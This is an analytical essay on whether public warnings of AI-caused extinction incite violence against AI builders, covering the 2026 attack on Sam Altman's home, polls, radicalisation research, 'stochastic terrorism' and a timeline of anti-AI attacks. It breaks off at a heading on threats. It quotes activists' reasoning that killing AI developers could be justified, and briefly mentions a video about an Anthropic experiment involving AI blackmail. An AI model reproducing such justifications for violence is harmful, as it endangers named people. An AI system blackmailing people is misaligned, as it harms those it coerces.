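# Does alarmist rhetoric about AI risk lead vulnerable people to violence? The arguments and the evidence

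## What is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

Some critics say that warning the public that AI could cause human extinction makes it more likely that someone will attack the people who build it. Those who give the warnings reply that they believe what they say, that they tell their followers to use only lawful methods, and that an attacker is responsible for his own acts. The dispute intensified in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed the incendiary rhetoric of "doomers".

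### The warning, and how many people share it

Doom messaging is public communication claiming that AI is likely to kill everyone, or nearly everyone, unless people stop or change its development. The term applies whether or not the message is true. The starkest version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has made the case for more than twenty years. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that engineers build a modern AI system by writing a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system talks like a person, and that nobody really understands what the numbers mean. If that process one day produces something far cleverer than people, he argues, controls that worked on weaker systems will probably fail, and engineers whose mistake kills everyone will get no second try.

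The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to humanity. But Yudkowsky points to a statement in which a few hundred computer scientists, Nobel laureates and others called for the risk to be taken as seriously as nuclear war.

The core of the AI safety movement, a loose set of researchers, writers, funders and campaigners, used to aim its warnings at elite institutions, but it now also pays to reach a mass audience. ControlAI, a British campaign group, drew just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a creator got 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, has funded 30 media projects. Sponsored creators do not have to believe the message. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode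 that ControlAI sponsored, told a newspaper that he leans towards thinking the idea that AI would kill us is silly.

The heads of the AI companies also spread the fear. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the leading American companies to slow development together, and that Elon Musk and Altman endorsed the call. This makes it harder to blame the public's fear on a fringe of doomers, since Altman is the most prominent target of the violence and he too has supported slowing down.

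The share of Americans who fear that AI could end humanity depends a good deal on how pollsters word the question. In September 2026, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Within days of Amodei's appeal, Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico about the size of the risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. 17% chose "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate", according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Earlier in the year, only 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI likely, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports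 that around March 41% were worried about the end of the human race, but that question covered any technology, not just AI.

The trend also differs by political ideology. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals who worried about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The view that AI is developing too fast is more common than the worry that it will end humanity. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% of adults held this view.

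The United States has more than 260 million adults, so even the 17% who call the destruction of humanity almost certain come to over 40 million people. This belief alone cannot be what turns a person into an attacker. Most people also seem to hold it lightly, and expressing it in a survey takes little conviction. Only 6% of the voters Jain surveyed placed AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of the whole sample thought extinction likely without ranking it as a leading concern.

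The word "alarmist" is misleading here because it assumes that the warning is exaggerated. Whether AI will kill everyone is a separate question from whether saying so endangers AI executives. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* pokes fun at people who confuse the two, as if a catastrophe were possible only when nobody could use it to argue for violence. A sincere and correct warning may still lead someone to violence, just as footage of real atrocities has helped to recruit terrorists.

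### Five kinds of message

Critics who speak of doomer rhetoric lump together statements that differ a great deal in what they ask a listener to feel or do.

In the mildest form of this rhetoric, speakers say that catastrophe is possible but not certain. They often give a percentage, but some just say "might." Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, tells strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die."

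A claim of near-certain doom leaves no such room. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions is that "literally everyone on Earth will die", and added that he did not mean some remote chance. Even this forecast is conditional on somebody building such an AI, which is why he could go on to ask governments to prevent it.

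Other messages blame named people. In the same article, Yudkowsky criticized Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, for boasting of making Google dance. "This is not how the CEO of Microsoft talks in a sane world," he wrote. In 2026 he called Musk's plan for a safe superintelligence groundless optimism. A researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 went further, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives" (quoted by Landymore). Under the theory that rhetoric leads to violence, such messages look more worrying than predictions alone because they identify a culprit, but harsh criticism of powerful executives is also an ordinary part of politics.

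Warlike metaphors are also common, but the enemy in them is usually the AI itself. Yudkowsky compared humanity facing a hostile superintelligence to "the 11th century trying to fight the 21st century", and asked readers to picture an alien civilization thinking at millions of times human speed. In both images, the people at the AI companies are among the victims.

The clearest candidate for a call to violence comes from a criminal case rather than a campaign. A reader commenting under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* quoted the criminal complaint over the Altman attack, which alleges that the accused man wrote that if he was going to "advocate for others to kill and commit crimes" he must lead by example. This is a second-hand report of an allegation. Yudkowsky also complains that some enthusiasts for faster AI have publicly goaded believers in doom to prove their sincerity by attacking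 someone.

### What the 2023 article asked for

Yudkowsky's article in TIME has caused more argument than any other text over where the line is. He proposed an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, the computations that produce the most powerful AI systems. Governments would track every specialised chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden computing cluster, he wrote, the countries in the agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and should accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban.

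Many readers took this as a call for violence. Yudkowsky answered within two days that all law ultimately rests on force, that he had been frank about the harm his proposal could involve so that people could argue against accepting it, and that lawful force differs from unlawful force. He also denied having proposed a nuclear first strike. He meant that a nuclear-armed country might retaliate after a conventional attack on its datacenter. In 2026 he restated the distinction, saying that state force should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", so that people who obey the law need not fear it, whereas a man with a truck bomb gives nobody that assurance.

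Yudkowsky is right about the wording of the article, which is addressed to governments and never invites an individual to attack anybody. He says his opponents have also misquoted him, using a phrase about "bombing datacenters" that leaves out the treaty. But his record on nuclear weapons is less consistent than he made it sound. A commenter found an earlier spoken remark of his about a treaty between the United States and China that did involve using nuclear weapons. Another commenter supplied his reply to that discovery, in which he said he had forgotten the remark, withdrew it and apologised.

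Better critics don't argue about whether the proposal counts as "violence". One of them, commenting on a copy of the article posted to a forum as *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, thought the label was beside the point because the proposal would be an "unprecedented sanctioning of force" and a bad precedent. States did not stop the spread of nuclear weapons by signing a treaty to bomb anyone they suspected of having a reactor. Yudkowsky partly concedes this, agreeing that striking a country that never signed would be extraordinary, and cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor as the nearest precedent.

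But that is an objection to a foreign policy. Someone who thinks the article endangers AI executives has to argue that a reader told that a threat justifies risking nuclear war may conclude that it also justifies much smaller acts of violence by individuals. At least one reader has rejected the boundary between states and individuals outright. In the discussion under the 2026 essay, a commenter wrote that nobody should hope for sane people to abstain from "acting against people who seem to be trying to kill everyone". That comment shows that people can draw the inference, but not how often they do or whether those who draw it act on it.

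### Four claims in one

The charge that doom messaging "leads to violence" bundles together four claims, and evidence for one may be worthless for the next.

1. *Doom messages raise support for violence.* This is about opinion, and it is the easiest to test. Researchers can choose by lot who sees a frightening message and who sees a dull one, then ask both groups whether violence against AI companies is ever justified.
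2. *Doom messages raise the chance that someone attacks.* Here only evidence about attacks will do. A shift in survey answers would make the claim more plausible, but a message might also tip one unstable person into violence while leaving average opinion exactly where it was.
3. *The wording does this, and not the belief itself.* Someone calmly persuaded that a company will probably kill her family has heard no inflammatory language at all. To test the claim, a researcher must hold the stated danger fixed and vary the phrasing.
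4. *The speakers are to blame.* No experiment can settle this one, because it is a moral judgment. It turns on what speakers could foresee, what they did to discourage violence, and what silence would have cost.

The claim about wording has large practical consequences because speakers can change inflammatory phrasing and keep their message. If the belief itself leads people to violence, gentler language will achieve little, and critics are in effect asking people to stop saying what they think is true. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI risk, unintentionally ran a crude test of wording. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that his video about an Anthropic experiment flopped with "blackmail" in the title but reached 10 million views after he changed the word to "murder". Wording affects how many people click, but nobody measured whether it made any of these viewers angrier.

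Whether a warning is true has no direct bearing on whether it causes an attack, but it affects how much blame the speaker deserves. Suppressing a warning about a real danger could do far more harm than it prevents, and Yudkowsky argues on that ground that society should not let "any madman" hold important speech hostage. If the danger is imaginary, the speakers have put other people's safety at risk for nothing. Criminal law in the United States applies a much narrower test for incitement, under which the speaker must intend to produce imminent lawless action and be likely to succeed.

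### Opinion and action

Most research on the gap between supporting violence and committing it was prompted by the attacks of 11 September 2001. Officials and scholars at first tended to treat radicalisation as a single process leading from extreme ideas to violence. *Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) instead describes two separate pyramids, one for opinions and one for actions.

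The base of the opinion pyramid is people who do not care about a cause. The next level is people who believe in the cause but do not justify violence, followed by people who do justify it and, at the tip, the few who feel a personal moral duty to take up violence. The base of the action pyramid is people who do nothing, followed by people who act legally, people who break the law and, at the top, people whose lawbreaking targets civilians. People can skip levels in either pyramid, and their place in one does not determine their place in the other.

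McCauley and Moskalenko's numbers come from jihadist terrorism. Polls found that at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain, or about 50,000 adults in each country, thought suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was sometimes or often justified. The number who acted was perhaps in the hundreds. From this they draw their rule of thumb that 99% of people with radical ideas never act. People also join violent groups for reasons other than ideology, such as love, status, revenge or escape, and may adopt the ideology later or never.

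The model places most people who are frightened of AI at a very low level. A person who thinks extinction is almost certain but rejects violence does not hold a radical opinion in this sense. Members of PauseAI, which campaigns by lawful means for a halt to the most advanced AI development, are activists. Stop AI, a separate group that has used civil disobedience, would be one level higher, among the "radicals", which is a poor label because it covers peaceful lawbreaking as well as sabotage. *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2026) reports that activism and radicalism behave as separate dimensions in questionnaires about what people would be willing to do for a cause, which supports keeping the levels apart. A growing protest movement is therefore not in itself a sign that attacks are coming.

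The model has trouble explaining lone actors, people who attack without direction from a group, and these are the people critics of doom messaging worry about. Lone actors have no comrades to supply pressure or loyalty, so their step from opinion to action looks more direct. McCauley and Moskalenko think many of them resemble school shooters, isolated and often depressed, with a grievance that could have taken another form. But they concede that a rarer type, well connected and moved by unusual sympathy for victims, seriously challenges their model. Their example is Clayton Waagner, who shut down abortion clinics across the United States with anthrax threats and had turned to action after holding his stillborn granddaughter. If a doom message ever turned a healthy idealist directly into an attacker, that person would presumably be of this rarer type.

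### The missing comparison

A Substack account in the name of the man accused over the Altman attack had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about AI extinction. Evidence like this can show that an attacker encountered the message, but not that the message caused the attack. The book may have moved its reader to violence, a reader already bent on violence may have gone looking for a cause, or something else, such as illness or isolation, may have led to both the reading and the attack. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know what the same person would have done without the message, and nobody can observe that. The person might have done nothing, or might have attacked somebody else.

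Studies that look only at attackers have the same problem on a larger scale. McCauley and Moskalenko review a study of 117 home-grown jihadists that found political grievance to be their strongest common feature, but the researchers recognised that many peaceful Muslims might share the grievance. Another study, of a rarer kind, compared 58 terrorists with 28 radicals who had never turned violent. Distrust of government and hatred of Western foreign policy were common in both groups, so a researcher who had looked only at the terrorists might well have named those as the cause.

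The missing comparison is easier to approximate for whole populations. Researchers can sometimes use a natural experiment, in which an accident such as the reach of a radio signal exposes some people to a message but not others much like them. Attacks on AI companies are so rare, however, that even a strong effect could go undetected. Suppose there are 40 million believers, and doom messaging doubles the average number of attacks from one a year to two. All but two of the believers would still do nothing in a typical year, so the critics could be right even though nearly every believer is peaceful. But two attacks in one year wouldn't be enough to prove the critics right. If attacks occur independently, a country that averages one a year will have two or more in about one year out of four by chance.

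## Why might warnings of human extinction lead someone to violence?

The more careful critics of doom messaging argue that a warning of extinction, repeated to a huge audience, will sooner or later reach somebody who treats it as a reason to attack. They don't claim that frightened people tend to be violent. They argued this most strongly after the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026. The man accused of the attack opposed AI and had written about its supposed danger to humanity, as Lozano and Oyekanmi reported in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026).

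### The charge

Dean Ball, a former AI policy adviser to the Trump administration, wrote on X that "the rhetoric of the pause/stop crowd is out of control" and that it had always had the potential to cause violence, according to AFP's *‘Existential risk’: AI Panic Getting Out of Hand* (2026). He blamed this danger on the certainty of the arguments, according to The AI Daily Brief's *AI Populism Turns Violent* (2026). He added that leading campaigners' condemnations of violence sound to him like a "this is not financial advice" disclaimer rather than a sincere wish to prevent it.

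Others went further. The investor Garry Tan, in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, called the attack the "predictable endpoint" of an ideology. Jordan Schachtel wrote in Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* that the movement has a "structural incentive to commit political violence". The RealClearMarkets op-ed *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) blamed "the AI doomers" as a group for attacks on technology companies. These arguments imply far more violence than has occurred, since millions of people already hold the belief without attacking anyone.

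Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has criticised AI doomers for years, makes a narrower claim that this objection does not refute. She told AFP that extinction rhetoric "radicalises the most vulnerable individuals", which could be true even if only a few listeners turned violent.

Jordyn Abrams, a researcher at George Washington University's Program on Extremism, gave the fullest psychological version of this argument in July 2026. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026), she argued that people who sense an approaching apocalypse tolerate more risk, which makes them more willing to support or commit extreme acts. She criticised the industry more than campaigners. Her examples include Altman telling a Senate subcommittee about his "worst fears", Elon Musk calling AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, and the investor Peter Thiel lecturing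 on a Luddite antichrist.

### From a warning to a reason

The critics' argument has several links, and they differ a good deal in strength.

To someone who believes AI is going to kill eight billion people, almost any harm that might prevent it looks small. Schachtel asked what moral framework would allow a person who believed in such a threat to stop at writing op-eds. At least one campaigner has reasoned this way. In September 2024 Guido Reichstadter, an organiser of Stop AI, wrote that if people treated AI developers with precaution proportional to the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head". Weiss-Blatt quotes the remark in the Techdirt article *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* and notes that Stop AI describes itself as nonviolent.

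Ball's emphasis on certainty fits poorly with this link. Someone who multiplies probabilities by deaths would count a 10% chance of losing eight billion people as 800 million deaths, so a hedged forecast supports drastic action nearly as well as a confident one. Complete certainty would even remove the motive, because violence could not prevent the extinction. Ball could still be right about psychology, since people may find it easier to act on what feels like a fact than on an estimate, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

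A short deadline makes it look irresponsible to wait for an election, a treaty or better evidence. Abrams describes the trailer for a 2026 documentary in which a speaker mentions knowing people who work on AI risk and don't expect their children to reach high school. A deadline may also weaken the fear of punishment. Sam Kirchner, another Stop AI organiser, said on a podcast in 2024 that if everyone was going to be dead soon, "your criminal record doesn't matter". He was explaining a willingness to go to jail for protesting, but the same reasoning would also apply to a much longer sentence. But many warnings of extinction, such as the conditional "If anyone builds it, everyone dies", give no date.

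Blame for AI risk is also easier to pin on particular people. Climate change has billions of contributors, whereas a handful of companies with famous chief executives build the most advanced AI. Reichstadter wrote of OpenAI, "These people want to see you dead", which accuses them of intent rather than recklessness. Ball objected that campaigners call people like him murderers and traitors, and thought only they did this. That may be true within the AI debate, but prominent American politicians of both parties use such language constantly, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*.

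Mowshowitz thinks AI is likely to kill everyone, but he wants others on his side to stop calling people murderers or evil, even when they consider the words accurate, and to stop saying that AI companies brought violence on themselves. He would still let them say "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", because it states cause and effect without moral blame. This distinction seems sensible for speakers, but listeners who believe the statement and read the news can easily identify the people building AI and blame them.

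### A harm that has not happened yet

Fear of human extinction concerns a harm that has not happened yet, whereas most grievances behind political violence concern something that has already occurred, such as a lost job, a poisoned river or a war. The case for violence to prevent extinction therefore depends on believing both that the threat is real and that lawful means cannot stop it in time.

An attacker's motive may also affect his choice of target. Someone avenging an injury may want a symbolic one, while someone trying to prevent a catastrophe has more reason to look for people or equipment whose loss he believes would delay it.

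Doom messaging makes the threat more credible, but a speaker who also calls for a treaty can weaken the belief that no lawful remedy exists. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* spends most of its length arguing that only law could work. A reader commented below it, "And when the Law refuses to act? What then?", and complained that technology companies have the money to block any effective measure.

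The companies' conduct matters to this link as much as their critics' language. When Altman and Musk endorsed a joint slowdown in September 2026, a peaceful way out must have looked more plausible to anyone following the news. Lobbying against regulation presumably makes it look less plausible. Trying to silence the warnings would too, since believers who may not speak have one fewer lawful option. The AI Daily Brief, summarising research on political violence in general, reports that people are less likely to support it when they think democratic channels work.

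### Do ordinary rules lapse at the end of the world?

Abrams's boldest claim is that apocalyptic belief suspends normal ethics. She writes that the Islamic State used a vision of the end of days to create urgency and to excuse brutality on the grounds that the usual rules no longer applied. She also cites white supremacist accelerationists, who attack people and infrastructure to hasten the collapse of society.

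Neither comparison fits well. The Islamic State's leaders ordered their followers to kill and gave them a role in a prophesied war. Accelerationists want the collapse to come sooner, whereas people who fear AI want to prevent extinction. Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That would be about 100 million adults, almost all of whom obey the law, so apocalyptic belief by itself evidently doesn't make people abandon their ethics. The violent movements on her list also had leaders or writers who told people that killing was permitted.

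Abrams's closest case is Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who acted alone and wanted to destroy modern technology before it led to disaster. But even he was complaining largely about the present. She quotes the first line of his manifesto, where he writes that the consequences of the Industrial Revolution "have been a disaster".

Abrams concludes that AI leaders should be open about the risks while avoiding "doomerism", so that the public narrative rests on "facts and not fear". This is good advice for an executive who exaggerates the risks to make a product sound powerful. It offers little to a speaker who believes the frightening claims are true, and Abrams sets aside whether the warnings are genuine or credible. Her advice also works only if the harm comes from the tone of the warnings rather than from believing them.

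According to The AI Daily Brief, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argued that activism by non-experts now adds little, because experts are already discussing the danger, and that it risks violent outbreaks. Leaving the subject to experts would make sense if persuading them were the main task, but campaigners for a treaty also need support from voters and legislators, which they can't win that way.

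### Stochastic terrorism

Some people call what the critics describe "stochastic terrorism" ("stochastic" means random). This is the disputed idea that hostile messages to a mass audience make an attack statistically likely, though nobody can say who will carry it out. The risk analyst Gordon Woo used the phrase in passing in 2002, and a pseudonymous blogger gave it its present meaning in 2011. In this usage, "stochastic terrorist" refers to the speaker rather than the attacker.

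A standard example is Byron Williams. Police stopped him in California in 2010 when he was on his way to kill people at the Tides Foundation, a liberal charity. Williams was an avid viewer of the Fox News host Glenn Beck, who had attacked the foundation on air 29 times in eighteen months.

Molly Amman, a lawyer, and J. Reid Meloy, a psychologist, have tried to turn the idea of stochastic terrorism into a theory. Their 2025 paper, *Stochastic Terrorism and the Authoritarian Mindset*, connects it to authoritarian followership and to large groups that regress into narcissistic and paranoid states. Warnings of AI doom fit this theory poorly, because they usually present a machine as the main villain and the best-known speakers tell their audiences not to attack anyone. But Amman and Meloy have also written that a speaker's intent may range from naivety to an active hope for bloodshed, a looser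 standard under which a sincere person who deplores violence could still fit their description of the speaker.

If the theory leaves out intent, it could condemn people for making accurate statements. In 2012 Floyd Corkins set out to commit mass murder at the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian group he had found on the Southern Poverty Law Center's list of anti-gay organisations. Even if the Center described the group accurately, the theory could class the Center as a kind of terrorist. The same would apply to a journalist who exposed a war crime and so inspired an attack on the culprit.

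One fix is to count only speech that demonises its target falsely or misleadingly. This works for the journalist but helps little in the AI dispute. Whether it is false or misleading to call AI executives a danger to everyone alive depends on how dangerous AI is, and the two sides disagree about that.

The essayist Scott Alexander objects to the concept of stochastic terrorism because its standard would condemn most strong political speech. Someone who says that an insurer's refusals kill patients, or that a president is destroying democracy, also gives an unstable listener a motive for violence. The Washington Examiner's *When is political speech incitement?* makes a similar complaint about Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who called the broadcaster Tucker Carlson a stochastic terrorist for talking about her. It argues that her definition would make someone culpable merely for criticising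 a politician before a large audience.

Critics also say that people apply the label "stochastic terrorism" only to their opponents. City Journal's *The Stochastic Terror Lie* accuses the left of applying it only to the right. Ben Burgis, quoted in the blog *Queer Theory, Political Economy, and Life Beyond the State* (2024), writes that he has "never seen anyone consistently apply this theory". The blog defends the idea as a claim about aggregate risk, not about single speeches. This defence is reasonable, because selective use doesn't make a theory false. But critics of doom messaging have mostly used the idea to blame particular people for a particular attack, and a claim about aggregate risk can't show that those people were responsible.

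*Dismantling "Stochastic Terrorism"* accepts much of Alexander's objection and proposes a narrower target. It argues that the law should leave such speech alone unless it meets the test for incitement, but that society should shun people who openly endorse or celebrate violence. Nearly all doom messaging would be acceptable by that standard. Reichstadter's remark about bullets might not be, and neither would much of what strangers wrote on Instagram after the April attack, where the comment "I hope that Molotov is okay" received 4,631 likes. Mowshowitz thought those comments had nothing to do with fear of extinction.

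### One listener in 200 million

The statistical core of the idea is sound, and a made-up example shows why. Suppose that 200 million people hear that AI may kill everyone, and that each has a 1 in 200 million chance of carrying out an attack because of it in a given year. The expected number of attacks is

200,000,000 × (1 ÷ 200,000,000) = 1 a year.

If the messages became more frightening and the chance doubled to 2 in 200 million, the expected number would rise to two. These figures are illustrative, as nobody knows the real ones.

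No survey could detect such a change. A poll of 10,000 listeners would have roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of including either of the two expected attackers, and pollsters couldn't tell which respondent he was. The whole increase could also come from a single listener, so an experiment that finds no average effect can't rule out the critics' claim.

Counting attacks works better but takes a long time. Even a researcher who knew that the old rate was exactly one a year would need about ten years of records at the new rate to have a good chance of telling the two rates apart. Much else would change in those ten years, including AI itself.

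Tenobrus, a pseudonymous commentator whom both Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz quote, calls stochastic terrorism "unfalsifiable". That is roughly right about a single attack, but researchers could in principle test the general claim by comparing large populations over many years. The arithmetic shows that a deadly effect could be too small to detect, not that one exists. A movement that gives frightened people something lawful to do might also halve the chance of an attack without anyone noticing.

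Defenders of the warnings can use the same multiplication. If a campaign lowered the chance that AI kills eight billion people by one in a billion, it would save eight lives on average. Critics who count a tiny increase in the risk of an attack also have to count a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction, and both numbers are guesses.

### Does violence follow from the belief?

Many of the people who say that believing AI could cause human extinction justifies violence do not hold that belief themselves. Mowshowitz collects posts in which opponents of the AI safety movement challenge its members to act on their convictions. One asked a campaigner why she didn't bomb a data centre. Another told a writer who had condemned the attack that it was incoherent to expect Altman to cause human extinction and also oppose killing him. Mowshowitz describes this as a trap, because believers are treated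 as monsters if they endorse violence and as insincere if they reject it.

If rhetoric can lead an unstable person to attack someone, then it is especially reckless to tell people who believe AI could cause human extinction that their beliefs require violence. That makes it an odd argument for people worried about dangerous rhetoric to use.

The inference also fails as logic. To get from the warning to the act, somebody has to accept three things:

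1. AI will probably kill everyone unless people stop it.
2. Attacking those who build it would make this less likely.
3. If an attack would make it less likely, an attack is permissible.

Warnings of extinction give someone a reason to believe the stakes are high, but no reason to believe violence would help. High stakes magnify a mistake as much as a success. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with Yudkowsky, put it this way: "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, an essay written for readers who already fear extinction, points out that a bad situation can always get worse. If eight billion people are at risk, raising the probability of extinction from 98% to 99% would kill 80 million more people on average. Someone who reasons this way would give the harm to the victim almost no weight and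 judge an attack by whether it raises or lowers humanity's chance of survival.

### Would an attack do any good?

Yudkowsky argues that violence would not prevent extinction, because partial success does less good against AI than in other causes. Activists who stop one coal-fired power station keep some carbon out of the air, and opponents of abortion who change the law in one state may prevent a thousand abortions a year there. But in his view, shutting down 5% of AI research would make everyone die slightly later rather than save 5% of humanity. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, its owners would replace him, and if one company failed, its rivals would buy the chips.

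This argument is persuasive about any single executive or company, but Yudkowsky's main analogy is weak. He compares violence to killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer. A commenter objected that no attacker would see his act this way, because he thinks his victim is helping to drive the AI race and that removing him would buy time. Yudkowsky has partly conceded this by saying that everyone would die "slightly" later. A person with no other hope may think a short delay is worthwhile.

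The practical case therefore also has to show that violence does damage. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* lists more than a dozen ways it might. The most serious is that violence could prevent an international agreement. A worldwide halt needs China's cooperation, and the Chinese government would probably refuse to deal with any movement it associated with terrorism. Frightened executives might speed up AI development instead of slowing it down. AI companies could cite security as a reason to end outside audits and treat worried employees as suspects. Soares added that leaders who might otherwise support the cause would feel like cowards giving in to terrorists.

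One of the readers who objected to that essay thought a violent faction could keep its distance from the mainstream, as radical environmentalists have done without much harm to ordinary environmentalism. The aftermath of the April attack suggests otherwise. PauseAI said the accused man had no role in the organisation and had only posted on its public chat server, but Tan still called him "a 20-year-old PauseAI member".

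A commenter under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* summarised a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues, who pooled experiments in which people read about protests. Reading about nonviolent protest made people more favourable to the protesters' cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a modest effect. The estimate for violent protest was −0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12. This suggests that violent protest loses the benefit of nonviolent protest, but there is no clear sign that it turns readers against the cause. Another commenter complained that such studies miss the effects of intimidation, and that few scholars want to publish a paper saying that violence works. Reading about a protest is also very different from an attempt on someone's life, so the claim that attacks would wreck the movement remains a forecast, though a plausible one.

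### Practical reasons and moral ones

These are all reasons why violence would fail, and a desperate reader may disagree with them. After the April attack, a pseudonymous critic, XLR8Harder, pointed out that thinking violence is ineffective is different from not wanting it. Someone who refrains from violence only because he expects it to fail could become violent if he changes his mind about that.

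Mowshowitz dismisses this objection. He says that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective", and that people dwell on its futility because that is less obvious than its immorality, which nearly everyone already accepts. But the audience that matters is the few who may not accept it. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, others in AI safety agreed that trying to murder Altman was evil, yet doubted that saying so would persuade anyone contemplating terrorism. Neither the moral nor the practical argument will persuade every listener, which is a good reason to make both.

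Even people who are not pacifists have several moral objections to the third premise, that an attack is permissible if it would help. One is that a rule allowing anyone to kill whoever he believes is endangering humanity would allow people on every side to kill each other, so it would protect nobody. Mowshowitz reports that some AI enthusiasts have called for violence against AI's opponents on the theory that AI will cure diseases, so anyone who delays it is a murderer.

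Ordinary thinking about self-defence is also stricter than the third premise. It generally allows someone to use force in defence of others only if the threat is imminent, the force is proportionate, milder means would not work, and the force would help to avert the harm. This is why the critics' links are more worrying together than apart. Unlimited stakes seem to make any force proportionate, a short deadline suggests that the threat is imminent, closed institutions rule out milder means, and a named culprit provides the aggressor. A listener who accepts all four may feel that he has a moral case and not just a grievance. But he still has no good reason to think the attack would avert the harm. The attack is wrong partly because it would be futile, so Yudkowsky's practical argument is more of a moral argument than his critics allow.

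Some readers may still be convinced that an attack would succeed. When people asked Yudkowsky whether terrorism would be worthwhile if it could stop AI, he denied having said so and pointed them to his old essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". In it he argues that human brains evolved to produce noble-sounding excuses for doing harm, and that a person who concludes that a terrible act would serve the greater good should take this as evidence that his reasoning has gone wrong and keep to the rule against it.

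Opposition to abortion offers some evidence that moral rules can restrain people from violence. Millions of Americans believe that abortion is killing children now, and by Yudkowsky's own account, partial success in stopping it would achieve something. The practical case against violence is therefore weaker for them than for people who fear AI, yet hardly any of them attack clinics. Most people apparently keep to their moral rules even when breaking them seems likely to do more good than harm. The rare exception is harder to restrain by asking him to distrust his own judgement, because a man who is sure that he alone has seen the danger will struggle to doubt himself.

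## How much violence against AI has there been, and how much came from fear of extinction?

Between January 2025 and early December 2026, at least nine attacks or alleged plots had some connection to AI, data centres or related technology. Only one, the firebombing of Sam Altman's home in April 2026, has a known link to fear of human extinction. Anarchists claimed four of the others, citing war, surveillance or energy use. An alleged plotter in Rome wanted to bring down technological society, and whoever shot at a house in Indianapolis apparently objected to a data centre. The motive in the remaining two cases is unclear.

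### The attacks

*War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026), an article for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, lists seven of the nine. Its timeline starts in November 2025, when an anarchist cell set fire to the construction site of an AI campus at a data centre in Meudon, France. The cell said that Equinix, which owns the data centre, was helping to develop AI for border control and for weapons used in Gaza. Two months later the Vulkangruppe, an anarchist network with at least 13 attacks on infrastructure since 2011, claimed responsibility for an attack on power cables in Berlin. The group said it was resisting the fossil fuel industry and AI's electricity use.

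Six of the nine incidents fell within ten days in April 2026. The first was the arrest in Rome of a 26-year-old man who ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers. Italian authorities allege that he was preparing acts of terrorism inspired by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Three days later someone fired at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre project. Investigators reportedly found a note there reading "No Data Centers" (Counter Extremism Project, *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*).

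Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, reported that two people aged 25 and 23 allegedly shot at Altman's home from a car two days after the firebombing. Police later caught them, but it was unclear whether they had meant to target Altman. The article presents both incidents as an escalation of anti-AI feeling, although only the firebombing has an alleged anti-AI motive.

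The latest of the nine attacks shows how slowly such cases can come to light. In June 2026, police in Mesa, Arizona, found an injured man inside an electrical substation. *Suspect electrocuted while tampering with Mesa utility substation, police say* (Weiss, 2026) reported it as tampering. Five months later, a grand jury indicted a 23-year-old man who, authorities say, had tried to put a homemade bomb on a circuit breaker (Corrado, 2026, *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation*). The link to AI is that the substation supplies a nearby data centre (Rossmann, 2026, *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation*). *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (Focal News, 2026) describes the charges in detail but gives no motive. Anyone counting attacks on AI infrastructure that summer would probably have left this case out,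 and it may still turn out not to belong in the count.

### The threats

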